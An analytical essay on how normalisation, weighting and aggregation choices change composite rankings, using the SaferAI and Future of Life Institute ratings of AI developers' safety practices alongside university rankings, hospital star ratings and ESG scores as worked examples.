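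Anthropic comes first on the plain average, a point ahead of OpenAI. The next table shows averages across the four domains after converting each domain's scores to a relative scale, with each developer's place in brackets. The last column shows each developer's average rank across the four domains, so lower is better there.

| Developer | Plain average | Min-max | Z-score | Share of the best | Average rank |
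|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.25 (1) | 0.864 (2) | 1.45 (2) | 0.891 (2) | 2.00 (2) |
| OpenAI | 33.25 (2) | 0.896 (1) | 1.53 (1) | 0.910 (1) | 1.75 (1) |
| G42 | 24.25 (3) | 0.558 (3) | 0.45 (3) | 0.634 (3) | 4.75 (3) |
| Meta | 21.25 (4) | 0.551 (4) | 0.40 (4) | 0.619 (4) | 5.25 (4) |
| Google DeepMind | 20.50 (5) | 0.506 (5) | 0.24 (5) | 0.585 (5) | 5.63 (5) |
| Microsoft | 18.25 (6) | 0.354 (8) | −0.22 (8) | 0.469 (8) | 6.75 (6) |
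| Amazon | 17.75 (7) | 0.368 (7) | −0.19 (7) | 0.476 (6) | 7.00 (7) |
| xAI | 16.00 (8) | 0.377 (6) | −0.16 (6) | 0.471 (7) | 7.13 (8) |
| NVIDIA | 15.50 (9) | 0.293 (9) | −0.43 (9) | 0.410 (9) | 7.50 (9) |
| Magic | 11.00 (10) | 0.187 (10) | −0.79 (10) | 0.319 (10) | 9.38 (10) |
| Naver | 10.00 (11) | 0.108 (11) | −1.03 (11) | 0.258 (11) | 9.88 (11) |
| Cohere | 7.75 (12) | 0.049 (12) | −1.24 (12) | 0.208 (12) | 11.00 (12) |

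OpenAI ranks first on all four relative scales. Min-max and z-scores move xAI from eighth to sixth and Microsoft from sixth to eighth. The bottom four developers keep the same ranks on every scale.

The cause is that the domains have different ranges. Scores run from 5 to 28 in risk analysis, a range of 23 points, and from 7 to 49 in governance, a range of 42. Min-max divides by the range, so a point gained in risk analysis adds 1/23 to a company's scaled score, while a point in governance adds only 1/42. Mukhametzyanov's *Basic Principles and Techniques of Normalization* describes how linear methods compress each criterion by an amount that depends on its range, which changes how much that criterion contributes to the result.

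For this table we can work out the hidden weights exactly. A developer's min-max average is

¼ × [(*x*₁ − min₁)/*r*₁ + (*x*₂ − min₂)/*r*₂ + (*x*₃ − min₃)/*r*₃ + (*x*₄ − min₄)/*r*₄]

where *r* is the range of each domain. The minimums subtract the same amount from everyone, so they can't affect the order. The ranking is therefore the one we would get from the original percentages with weights proportional to 1/*r*. These come to 29.6% for risk identification, 32.2% for risk analysis, 20.6% for risk treatment and 17.6% for governance, where SaferAI gives each domain 25%. Z-scores divide by the standard deviation instead and produce nearly the same weights (28.4, 32.6, 20.2 and 18.8%).

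Anthropic leads OpenAI by 3 points in treatment and 14 in governance, a total of 17, while OpenAI leads by 6 in identification and 7 in analysis, a total of 13. After min-max scaling, Anthropic's leads add up to 3/36 + 14/42 = 0.42 and OpenAI's to 6/25 + 7/23 = 0.54. xAI rises for the same reason. It does well in the two domains with narrow ranges and has the lowest mark in treatment, where the range is wide.

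Average ranks depend on an even smaller decision, how to count ties. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all have 21% for risk analysis and share third to fifth place, so the table counts each as fourth. If the rater counts all three as third, as sports tables usually do, Anthropic's average rank becomes 1.75 and it ties with OpenAI.

The four domain scores did not need rescaling because they already share an absolute scale, with the same seven marks defined in the same words. The OECD handbook advises against normalising indicators in such cases. It gives the example of an index whose indicators were all percentages of enterprises, where normalising would have lost the meaning of the percentages. But Domínguez-Torreiro gives a reason to rescale even when the units match, which is to stop the most variable indicators from unduly influencing the total.

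Whether that influence is undue depends on why governance scores vary so much. If some companies really have far stronger governance than others, the wide range is informative and a rater should keep it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while risk analysis for AI may need methods that people are still developing. If so, some of the spread in governance scores reflects how easy it is to write a good governance policy, and a rater might reasonably want governance to count for less. It would be better to say so and change the weights openly, which would also affect this table, than to let a scaling formula reduce governance's influence.

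### How a third company can reverse the order of two others

Rank reversal happens when two companies swap places because the rater added, removed or rescored a third. Under min-max, G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, leads Meta by 0.558 to 0.551. If we delete OpenAI's row and recalculate, Meta leads G42 by 0.612 to 0.596, although neither company's framework has changed.

Dividing scores by each domain's range puts G42 ahead of Meta, but removing OpenAI reverses their order. OpenAI has the highest score in risk identification and risk analysis, and without it the ranges there shrink from 25 points to 19 and from 23 to 22. Meta leads G42 in these domains by 6 and 9 points, so its combined advantage grows from 6/25 + 9/23 = 0.63 to 6/19 + 9/22 = 0.72. G42's combined advantage in treatment and governance stays at 4/36 + 23/42 = 0.66. With z-scores, G42 stays ahead, but its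 lead falls from 0.054 to 0.002. On SaferAI's own scale, G42 leads by 3 percentage points with or without OpenAI.

These results illustrate the mechanism and are not findings about the firms. SaferAI publishes scores as whole percentages, so each domain score could be off by up to half a point. An error of that size in one domain would move a company's min-max average by 0.003 to 0.005. Rounding in a few domain scores could therefore erase G42's 0.007 lead over Meta or change the order of Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. OpenAI's 0.032 lead over Anthropic is about the most that rounding could produce. A scorer's choice between 25% and 50% on a single criterion can matter more than rounding.

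Decision theorists have worried about such reversals for decades. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces the systematic study of them to Belton and Gear, who examined the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which sets priorities using people's comparisons of options. They found that adding an inferior or nearly identical option could change the order of the original ones. Critics took this as a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on whether a third is available.

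Ranks resist outliers, but they are vulnerable to changes in the other models being compared. AI benchmarks often order models by mean win rate, the share of rivals that a model beats, averaged over tests. *fev-bench* (2025) includes a short proof that this always gives the same order as average rank. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives an example with two models, one scoring 10, 10 and 10 on three tests and the other 12, 12 and 8. The second wins two tests out of three. When a third model with 9, 9 and 9 joins, the first two tie, because the first beats the newcomer on every test and the second beats it on only two. With another such newcomer, the first model goes ahead, by 0.78 to 0.67. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that a model can also lose ground while its own results stay the same, because a rival trained on one of the tests and moved above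 it.

This could happen often in safety ratings because the list of rated companies keeps changing. Stelling and colleagues name six more developers, including Mistral, that could still join SaferAI's table by publishing the frameworks they promised. If SaferAI used min-max, one strong newcomer could reverse the order of two companies already in the table.

### Setting the top institution to 100

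The Shanghai ranking of universities expresses scores as a share of the best score twice. In ShanghaiRanking's *Academic Ranking of World Universities Methodology 2024* (2024), the leading institution on each of six indicators gets 100, and each other institution's score is its figure as a percentage of the leader's. ShanghaiRanking then weights and adds the six scores, and rescales the totals in the same way, so that the highest is 100.

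The 2026 scores in ShanghaiRanking's *Academic Ranking of World Universities (ARWU)* show both steps. With the published weights, the top university's indicators add up to 95.9 and the second's to 76.9. Dividing both by 95.9 gives the published totals of 100.0 and 80.2. This can't change the order, since every total is divided by the same number, but it hides how far the top university falls short of leading on every indicator.

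Scaling each indicator to its leader can change the order of the other universities. The top university also has the highest figure for highly cited researchers. If that figure had been 10% higher, every other university's score on the indicator would have been an eleventh lower. The Chinese university in 18th place gets much more of its total from this indicator than the Swiss university in 19th. If we hold the per-capita indicator fixed, their weighted totals would fall from 46.3 and 46.1 to 45.0 and 45.2, and they would swap places because of hiring at a third university.

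Applied to SaferAI's averages, the final step would turn Anthropic's 34% into 100 and OpenAI's 33% into 97. The order would stay the same, but readers would no longer see that no developer reaches 50% in any domain, which is probably the most important fact in the table.

### Hospital star ratings under two scales

The best evidence on how much the scale matters in a real rating comes from American hospitals. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the country's main public health insurance programmes, rates hospitals from one to five stars. In 2021 it converted 49 measures to z-scores, grouped them into five domains, and weighted four domains at 22% each and the fifth at 12%.

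In *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification*, Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2022) recalculated the stars of all 3,339 rated hospitals using other methods they considered reasonable. They first tested three changes separately: replacing the z-scores with an absolute scale from 0 to 100 for each measure, regrouping the measures into six domains based on their correlations, and giving the original five domains equal weight. They then ran 10,000 simulations that varied all three choices at once, including a wide range of weights.

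| Change | Hospitals with a different star rating | Average change in position (percentile points) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scales instead of z-scores | 55.4% | 15.4 |
| Regrouped measures | 31.9% | 6.6 |
| Equal domain weights | 24.5% | 2.6 |
| All three varied together, on average | 51.8% | 15.0 |

The differences between the first three rows are far too large to be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 1.5 percentage points either way. Changing the scale moved 9.9% of hospitals by two stars or more, while neither of the other two single changes moved more than 1% that far. The combined figure is lower than the figure for scales alone because many of the simulations kept the z-scores.

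Time spent in the emergency department shows why the two scales disagree so much. Patients at the average hospital spent a median of 151 minutes there, with a standard deviation of 46 minutes. A hospital at 151 minutes gets a z-score of 0, in the middle of a scale from −3 to +3. Barclay and colleagues reasoned that a proper assessment takes some minimum time, so a rating should not reward hospitals for rushing it, and that beyond some point most of the harm from waiting has already happened. They therefore gave full marks for anything under 120 minutes, with scores falling smoothly to nearly zero beyond 600. On this scale 151 minutes scores 99 out of 100. Both scores are correct, because the hospital is average among its peers and has almost nothing left to gain on this measure.

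The study doesn't show that the absolute scale is the right one. Another team might have set the limits at 90 and 300 minutes, and Barclay and colleagues chose theirs partly by looking at the range of times hospitals recorded, so their absolute scale still depends somewhat on the group. Some of the 55.4% also comes from a general rise in grades. Under the absolute scales, 15.3% of hospitals got five stars, up from 11.1%, and 4.4% got one star, down from 9.6%. But hospitals also moved by an average of 15 percentile points, so their ranking changed considerably too.

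The broad groups were more stable. On average, 79% of the hospitals with four or five stars still had four or five stars in the simulations. A patient can put some trust in the difference between five stars and two, but much less in the difference between five and four.

### The case for relative scales

To use an absolute scale, a rater has to define good performance, and often there is no agreed definition. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) sells sustainability scores based on percentile ranks, which are descended from the Refinitiv scores in the studies of company size. LSEG (2026) writes that it "does not presume to define what 'good' looks like". It compares companies with others in the same industry on environmental and social matters, and with others in the same country on governance. With percentile ranks, a rater can score thousands of companies on a measure such as water use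 without deciding how much water a brewery should need, and outliers have little effect on the scores.

Fixed limits also have problems. *TOPSIS-RAD* (Costa, Lima and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to prevent rank reversal in a popular method that ranks options by their distance from an ideal. Taking the limits from outside the group prevents reversals because each converted score then depends only on the option's own marks. But the person setting the limits may not know how high or low performance can go. If a newcomer exceeds the upper limit, the rater must either exclude it or move the limit, and moving it can bring reversals back. Limits can also be too wide. The paper gives the example of a scale from 0 to 100 on which real scores run from 15 to 40 and 35 already counts as high. SaferAI's domain scores run from 5 to 49. Costa and colleagues propose excluding options below a minimum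 and capping marks at a level the decision-maker considers good enough, as with the 20 days of testing above.

Fixed limits don't remove hidden weights either. Suppose SaferAI permanently set the top of each domain at its current peer ceiling, which combines the best marks of all twelve developers. The ceilings are 47% for identification, 39% for analysis, 54% for treatment and 75% for governance. Adding a new developer could then never reverse the order of two others. But dividing by these ceilings would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, by 0.642 to 0.626, because governance has the highest ceiling and each point there would count for less. The rater therefore still has to justify where a fixed scale begins and ends.

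The case against relative scales is stronger in safety, because the whole group may be doing badly. Seven of SaferAI's twelve developers score 0% for involving internal auditors. LSEG's percentile formula would give each of them (0 + 3.5)/12 = 0.29, which is a C- on its conversion table. No developer scores above 10% for having a process to discover unfamiliar kinds of risk. If all twelve had scored zero on this, the formula would give each of them 0.5, a C+, and LSEG describes a C as satisfactory relative performance. An investor choosing between the twelve companies could accept a relative score, but a regulator or a member of the public wants to know whether any of them is prepared.

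Relative scales can't show progress or decline that all developers share. If every developer weakened its framework by the same amount, their min-max scores and z-scores would not change. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar objection to the frameworks themselves, because several companies judge their own risks relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

A relative scale also doesn't avoid defining what is good. LSEG decides which measures to include, whether more of each is better or worse, and that an undisclosed policy counts as no policy. It leaves open only how much is enough. SaferAI defines how much is enough by drawing on older high-risk industries. A developer could fairly object that AI is different, but it would at least have a written standard to dispute.

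LSEG now offers both relative and absolute scores. It still uses its percentile method, but in 2026 it launched a second set of scores, which *Introducing the LSEG ESG Scores*, by Dodsworth, Schlich and colleagues, describes as the product of several years of redesign. The new scores run from 0 to 5. According to A-Team Insight, which covers financial data, they are based on thresholds, with 0 labelled "not aware" and 5 "leading". The European Union's rules on ESG ratings let the rater choose either kind but, as LSEG's compliance tables show, require it to disclose whether a rating is absolute or relative.

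## Stated weights and effective weights

SaferAI's rubric gives each of its four domains a stated weight of 25%, so four more points in any domain add one point to a developer's total. The domains may still contribute unequally to the differences between developers' totals. A domain's effective weight is its contribution to those differences, which depends on its stated weight, how widely its scores vary, and how closely they correlate with scores in the other domains.

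If every developer scored 20% for governance, the domain would add five points to each total and leave the differences between developers unchanged. A domain's correlation with the others also affects its effective weight, because domains whose scores rise and fall together move the total in the same direction.

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) illustrates both effects with a dean who rates academics by giving equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the three are uncorrelated but marks for publications have seven times the variance of each of the other two, publications explain 78% of the variance in the overall score, and teaching and administration 11% each. The dean could rescale the marks so that all three have the same variance. But if good teachers also tend to be good administrators, with a correlation of 0.7, teaching and administration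 explain 66% each and publications only 23%, even though the weights are still equal.

### How much of the score an indicator explains

Paruolo and colleagues measure the influence of an indicator *x*ᵢ on an overall score *y* by

*S*ᵢ = V[E(*y* | *x*ᵢ)] / V(*y*)

where E is an average and V a variance. Take all the institutions with the same mark on the indicator and average their overall scores, then repeat for every other mark. *S*ᵢ is the variance of those averages divided by the variance of all the overall scores. If it is 0.8, holding the indicator fixed would remove 80% of the variance in the total, on average. When the relationship is a straight line, *S*ᵢ is simply the squared correlation between indicator and total. Correlated indicators explain some of the same variance, so the values can add up to more than 1.

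The 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking shows how far influence can differ from stated weights. The last column rescales the *S* values to sum to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Indicator | Stated weight | *S* | Share of total *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of academics | 40% | 0.81 | 36% |
| Opinion of employers | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
| Staff-student ratio | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
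| Citations per academic | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |
| International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |

The staff-student ratio, the ranking's main measure of teaching, had twice the stated weight of employers' opinions but less than half their influence.

In the Shanghai ranking of the same year, the stated weights were 10% or 20%, but the rescaled influences all fell between 14% and 19%. Academic performance per head (weighted at 10%) explained more of the total than articles in the main citation indexes (weighted at 20%), at 0.76 against 0.70. The six Shanghai indicators had an average correlation of 0.68, so a university that did well on one usually did well on the rest, and the weights made little difference to the indicators' relative influence. Paruolo and colleagues found the same in the United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index and described its weights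 as "little more than cosmetic".

New weights often can't fix this. For the two university rankings and the 2009 development index, Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would give each indicator its stated relative importance. In all three cases at least one weight had to be negative, so doing better on that indicator would lower the overall score. A rater in that position has to change the indicators or how it combines them, or stop describing the weights as measures of importance.

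### Which domains drive SaferAI's ranking

The next table applies this to SaferAI's twelve developers. It assumes straight-line relationships because twelve companies are too few to fit curves. The last column shows each domain's "effective weight", an older measure that Paruolo and colleagues trace to the psychometricians Stanley and Wang, who introduced the term. It is the domain's stated weight times its covariance with the total (how far the two vary together), divided by the variance of the total. Effective weights always add up to 100%, but Paruolo and colleagues prefer *S* because an effective weight can be negative.

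| Domain | Stated weight | Standard deviation (points) | *S* | Covariance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 25% | 8.0 | 0.67 | 20.4% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 25% | 6.9 | 0.60 | 16.8% |
| Risk treatment | 25% | 11.2 | 0.79 | 31.3% |
| Risk governance | 25% | 12.0 | 0.70 | 31.5% |

By covariance share, treatment and governance account for 63% of the variation in the totals, though SaferAI gives them 50% of the weight. Their scores have the widest spreads, and developers that do well on one tend to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.75). The values of *S* are more even across domains. Risk identification has an *S* close to that of governance, largely because it has a correlation of 0.91 with risk analysis, so its *S* includes differences that both domains reflect.

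That overlap is a good reason not to choose weights just to equalise *S*. To give all four domains the same *S*, SaferAI would have to weight risk analysis at about 59%, governance at 32%, treatment at 9% and identification at almost nothing, which no risk manager would defend. Effective weights are more useful as a check. If a rater finds that two domains dominate the results, it can say so or ask whether that was the intention.

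For a reader who wants to know whether Anthropic's first place depends on the weights, there is a more direct calculation. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 14 points in governance and trails by a total of 10 across the other three domains. Let governance have weight *w* and let the other three domains share the rest equally, at (1 − *w*)/3 each. Anthropic's lead is then

14*w* − 10 × (1 − *w*)/3

which is positive only when *w* is above 10/52, or about 19%. At SaferAI's 25%, Anthropic leads by one point. At 15%, OpenAI leads by 0.7.

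Because the published scores are rounded, the true break-even weight could be anywhere from about 13% to just under 25%. But risk management theory gives no reason to choose a weight of 25% over 18%, so the table gives good reason to prefer Anthropic's framework to OpenAI's on governance but little reason to prefer it overall. By the same calculation, G42 ranks ahead of Meta whenever governance has a weight above about 14%. This makes G42's third place a little more secure, though it also depends on its governance score.

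### Equal, expert and statistical weights

Equal weights depend on where the rater draws the boundaries between domains, so they are not neutral, even though nobody has to argue that one domain matters more than another. Identification and analysis overlap so much that SaferAI could reasonably have merged them and averaged three domains. Governance and treatment would then count for a third each, and Anthropic's lead would grow from 1 point to 3.5.

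Experts can set weights directly. In budget allocation, each expert distributes 100 tokens among the indicators. This makes the value judgement explicit and lets critics see how far the experts disagree. SaferAI's researchers weighted their 65 criteria in a similar way. But an expert who puts 20 tokens on an indicator sets only its stated weight and can't be sure how much it will influence the rating.

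Raters who distrust opinion sometimes set weights statistically. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of indicators that varies most across the group. Without rescaling, the weights it produces for SaferAI's four domains are 18% for identification, 15% for analysis, 33% for treatment and 34% for governance. Governance gets the most weight because developers differ most on it, whether or not it does the most to prevent a disaster. The method would give almost no weight to a precaution that every developer neglects. Paruolo and colleagues note that such weights are hard to interpret and don't express what the rater values, and that one index of market regulation abandoned them for a simpler approach.

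Latent variable models assume that a hidden quality, such as how safe a hospital is, causes the results on all the visible measures. They give more weight to the measures that seem to reflect that quality best. American hospitals were rated with one for several years.

### The hospital rating that reweighted itself

When the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) launched its hospital star ratings in 2016, it sorted the measures into seven groups and fixed the group weights by policy: 22% each for mortality, safety, readmission and patient experience, and 4% each for three others. According to Adelman (2020), in *An Efficient Frontier Approach to Scoring and Ranking Hospital Performance*, people could accept those weights, but it was unclear how to weight the measures inside a group. CMS left that to a latent variable model, which could also adapt as measures came and went. For each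 measure *i*, the model assumed

*y*ᵢ = *ν*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ*f* + *ε*ᵢ

where *y*ᵢ is a hospital's result, *ν*ᵢ the average result, *f* the hospital's hidden quality and *ε*ᵢ random error. The number *δ*ᵢ, called the loading, says how strongly the measure reflects the hidden quality. CMS re-estimated the loadings from new data at every update. Measures that agreed with others in the group got higher loadings, and so did measures that covered more patients.

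The safety group contained eight measures, six of them infection rates. One of the others was PSI-90, which combines ten kinds of harm, including pressure ulcers and blood clots after surgery. The Yale research centre that developed the ratings for CMS reports in *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (YNHHSC/CORE, 2019) that PSI-90's loading had historically been above 0.90, while no other measure in the group had a loading above 0.20. A hospital's safety score was therefore mostly its PSI-90 score, which a patient would not expect of a score based on eight measures.

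For the update due in July 2018, CMS recalculated PSI-90 using new diagnosis codes, data from an entirely new period and new weights for the ten harms. Adelman reports that nearly all the weight in the safety group moved to complications from hip and knee surgery, which affect far fewer patients. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned from its preview that it would fall from five stars to three, although it had improved on many measures. *Rush University Medical Center*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Rush complained to CMS in May and that CMS attributed PSI-90's lower weight to the new codes. The American Hospital Association reported in AHA (2018) that CMS postponed the July ratings on June 12 to study how changes to the measures had affected them.

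Yale's document seems to contradict part of this, because its tables for July 2018 still show a loading of 0.88 for PSI-90 and 0.20 for hip and knee complications. Yale probably recalculated these loadings with revisions that CMS adopted for February 2019, including a different way of weighting the infection measures. If so, a technical change to other measures was enough to give PSI-90 the highest loading again.

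Adelman shows why a latent variable model can behave like this. Suppose a group has four measures. A and B have a correlation of about 0.5, as do C and D, but the two pairs are uncorrelated with each other. The model allows only one hidden quality, so it puts all the weight on whichever pair has the slightly higher correlation. A hospital scores 80 on A and B and 50 on C and D, then improves to 85 and 60 by the next update. If C and D have meanwhile become the more closely correlated pair across the country, the hospital's score falls from 80 to 60.

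The model suited the mortality group better than the safety group. Mortality loadings ranged from about 0.3 to 0.75 and hardly changed between updates. On a standard statistical check for a single hidden factor, mortality had a ratio of 9.55, well above the guideline of 3, while safety had 2.34. Yale also tried other ways of accounting for each measure's precision. Using the February 2019 data, PSI-90's loading was 0.90 when the model weighted measures by volume, 0.17 when it used confidence intervals and 0.09 when it ignored precision. The loading for bloodstream infections from central lines rose from 0.01 to 0.32 to 0.62 across the same three settings. The apparently objective method had moved the value judgement about how much each measure should count into a technical setting that few patients or hospital managers would ever examine.

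CMS resumed publishing ratings in February 2019 with modest fixes to the model. In December 2020 it announced that a simple average of the measures in each group, described in CMS (2020), would replace the model starting with the 2021 ratings. According to Quality Reporting Center's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), the ratings still use this average, so if a hospital reports all eight safety measures, each has a stated weight of 2.75%, an eighth of the group's 22%. U.S. News & World Report's *2025-2026 Best Hospitals Procedures Conditions Methodology* (2025) describes a similar change, from a latent variable model to what it calls a simpler, weight-based approach.

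A simple average doesn't equalise effective weights, because the measures still have different correlations with one another. It also doesn't settle how much each group should count, and changing to equal group weights would have given about a quarter of hospitals a different star rating in 2021. But a hospital can now work out in advance how much an improvement would raise its score. AI developers have even more reason to want fixed weights, because a model that was unstable with more than 3,000 hospitals would be unusable with a dozen companies.

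### Letting each company choose its weights

Adelman's solution gives each hospital the weights that most favor it when it is compared with the best performers under those same weights. A hospital that still scores badly can't blame the weights. But Adelman proves that, without further restrictions, a hospital with the best result on any one measure counts as fully efficient even if it is the worst on all the others. Adelman therefore keeps CMS's group weights and requires the weights inside each group to roughly reflect how many patients each measure affects.

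A simple version for SaferAI's table would let each developer choose the weights that suit it best, then score it as a percentage of the highest total any developer gets under those weights. Anthropic and OpenAI would both get 100%. Meta would put all its weight on risk analysis and get 96%. xAI would do the same and tie with Google DeepMind at 75%, and its 5% for risk treatment would not count. This is a serious flaw in a safety rating, because a developer shouldn't be able to give its weakest precautions no weight. The method is more informative about the bottom of the table, where Cohere gets only 29% even under its most favourable weights.

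Readers can also set the weights. The Yale document suggested a tool that would let patients choose the group weights and see every hospital's stars recalculated. An AI rating could offer the same to an investor who cares mainly about governance, provided the rater publishes its domain scores.

### The weights nobody wrote down in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute averages its six domains equally, so each has a stated weight of 16.7%. It sets no weights within domains. If reviewers counted every indicator in a domain equally, each of the ten information-sharing indicators would carry 1.7% of the Index, and each of the four governance indicators would carry 4.2%. Three of those four concern whistleblowing, so whistleblowing would carry 12.5%, while the three indicators on a company's internal testing for dangerous capabilities would total 8.3%. The 12.5% results from how the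 Institute grouped its indicators, and the Institute has published no argument for it. Whistleblowing may deserve that much weight, since employees may be the only people who see a danger coming.

Adding an indicator to a domain also reduces the weight of the others in it. In 2026 the Institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use of AI, bringing the domain to nine. If the indicators count equally, each of the seven older ones would drop from 2.4% of the total to 1.9%, and the four groups of safety benchmarks would fall from 57% of the domain to 44%. If the Institute had put military use under governance instead, that indicator would have carried 3.3% of the total.

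The domains don't have equal effective weights either. When we convert the published letter grades to numbers, the covariance share of existential safety is about 11%, against 20% for governance. Six of the nine companies have an F for existential safety, and the best grade is a D+, so the domain does little to separate them. This doesn't justify raising its weight, because the low grades still pull down every company's total, as they should on an absolute scale when a whole industry is unprepared. But existential safety contributes less to Anthropic's first place than the equal weighting suggests.

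In practice each reviewer decides how much an indicator counts, and there is a good case for that. Safety measures interact in ways that fixed weights don't capture. In Meta's case, a formula would add marks for the whistleblowing policy and subtract some for the non-disparagement agreement, but an expert can conclude that employees who fear legal action won't use the policy. Experts can also recognise that a new kind of evidence matters before anyone has revised the rubric.

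When reviewers choose their own weights, two of them can agree on every fact and still disagree on the grade. Suppose a company earns 1.0 for its legal structure, 3.0 each for the openness and quality of its whistleblowing policy, and 0 for how it treats people who speak up. A reviewer who puts 40% on each policy indicator and 10% on each of the other two gives the company 2.5, a C+. One who reverses those weights gives it 1.0, a D. The Institute acknowledges the tension between expert discretion and consistency, and its grading sheets define absolute standards to limit the variation. But reviewers can't use those standards to decide how to weigh a good policy against a bad culture.

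Because individual grades stay confidential, outsiders can't tell how much of this happens. The written comments might explain why Meta got a D+ for governance, but nobody outside could recompute the grade. The Institute could let reviewers keep their discretion but ask each of them to divide 100 points among a domain's indicators and explain any departure from that split. If it published the results without names, with the reviewers' permission, readers could see whether the panel disagreed about Meta's conduct or about how much weight to give a written policy.

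## Combining domains: averages, caps and minimum standards

Suppose a developer earned a B+ from the Future of Life Institute in five domains and an F for existential safety. Its average would be 2.75, a B-, and it would rank ahead of Anthropic, which leads the 2026 Index with 2.66. Letting a high score in one domain offset a low score in another is called compensation.

With an arithmetic mean, one point in a domain with weight *w*₁ offsets *w*₁/*w*₂ points in a domain with weight *w*₂, however well the company already scores in either. Under SaferAI's equal weights, gaining a point in governance offsets the loss of a point in risk treatment. In the American hospital ratings, a hospital that drops one standard deviation on safety can recover by gaining one on patient experience, or 1.8 on timely and effective care, which has a lower weight.

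### Other ways to combine domains

In the table below, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are a company's scores in *n* equally weighted domains. A floor, *f*, is the lowest acceptable score in a domain. A cap, *c*, is the highest total a company can receive if it misses the floor.

| Rule | Formula | What it rewards a company for improving next |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n* | Whichever domain is cheapest to raise |
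| Geometric mean | (*x*₁ × … × *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*) | Usually the weakest domain |
| Minimum | lowest of *x*₁ … *x*ₙ | Only the weakest domain |
| Mean with a cap | mean, but at most *c* if any domain is below *f* | The failing domain, if the cap is holding the company down |
| Mean with a deduction | mean, less a fixed penalty if any domain is below *f* | The failing domain, if *f* is within reach |

With a geometric mean, strong domains can still offset weak ones, but the weaker a domain is, the larger the gain needed elsewhere to offset a further drop in it. xAI scores 5% for risk treatment and 22% for risk identification. One more percentage point in treatment would raise its geometric mean by 0.65 points, while one more in identification would raise it by 0.15. Either would raise its arithmetic mean by 0.25.

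The next table applies four of these rules to SaferAI's scores. The last column uses an invented rule that caps a developer's overall score at 15% if it scores below 10% in any domain.

| Developer | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Mean with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.25 (1) | 32.4 (2) | 21 (2) | 34.25 (1) |
| OpenAI | 33.25 (2) | 33.0 (1) | 28 (1) | 33.25 (2) |
| G42 | 24.25 (3) | 23.0 (3) | 17 (3) | 24.25 (3) |
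| Meta | 21.25 (4) | 20.8 (4) | 15 (4) | 21.25 (4) |
| Google DeepMind | 20.50 (5) | 19.7 (5) | 12 (5) | 20.50 (5) |
| Microsoft | 18.25 (6) | 15.9 (7) | 7 (9=) | 15.00 (8=) |
| Amazon | 17.75 (7) | 17.1 (6) | 11 (6=) | 17.75 (6) |
| xAI | 16.00 (8) | 13.9 (9) | 5 (11=) | 15.00 (8=) |
| NVIDIA | 15.50 (9) | 14.9 (8) | 11 (6=) | 15.50 (7) |
| Magic | 11.00 (10) | 10.8 (10) | 8 (8) | 11.00 (10) |
| Naver | 10.00 (11) | 9.2 (11) | 7 (9=) | 10.00 (11) |
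| Cohere | 7.75 (12) | 7.4 (12) | 5 (11=) | 7.75 (12) |

The geometric mean puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic because OpenAI's scores are more even. Amazon passes Microsoft, which has only 7% for risk identification, and xAI drops to ninth because of its 5% for treatment. Rounding in the published scores could undo OpenAI's lead over Anthropic or NVIDIA's over xAI, but not Amazon's over Microsoft.

The geometric mean also removes one of the problems with scales. If a rater divides every score in a domain by the leader's score, or by any other fixed number, all the geometric means change by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. Under the arithmetic mean, that step was enough to put OpenAI first. The drawback is that a company with a zero in one domain gets a geometric mean of zero, whatever its other scores. Raters therefore often replace zeros with a small number, and the result depends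 heavily on which number they choose. With four domains, counting a zero as 0.1% instead of 1% cuts the company's score by 44%.

In 2010, the United Nations switched its Human Development Index to a geometric mean of health, education and income, so that high income could no longer make up so easily for short lives. The economist Martin Ravallion objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that the new formula had greatly reduced the implicit weight on long life in poor countries relative to rich ones. A poor country's index could rise with a little economic growth even while its health system was collapsing.

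This happens because a gain in one domain adds less to a geometric mean when the other domains are low. In SaferAI's table, another point of governance would raise Meta's geometric mean by 0.34 points and xAI's by 0.21, although they score almost the same on governance (15% and 16%). This difference is hard to defend when the domain is years of life, but it makes more sense for risk management, since a board that oversees weak precautions may well achieve less than one that oversees good ones.

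### The hospital safety rule

CMS is adding a penalty to the average in its hospital star ratings to limit how much high scores in other areas can offset poor safety. HFMA's *Medicare Program* (2025), a summary of the new rule by an association of hospital finance managers, reports that CMS found hospitals in the bottom quarter for safety usually got low overall ratings too, but a few still had five stars.

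CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2025), a fact sheet, describes the reform's two stages. In the 2026 ratings, a hospital in the bottom quarter for safety can get no more than four stars. From 2027, a deduction replaces the cap, and any hospital in the bottom quarter loses one star unless it has only one. Both rules apply only to hospitals with results on at least three of the eight safety measures, because CMS wanted reliable evidence before taking a star away.

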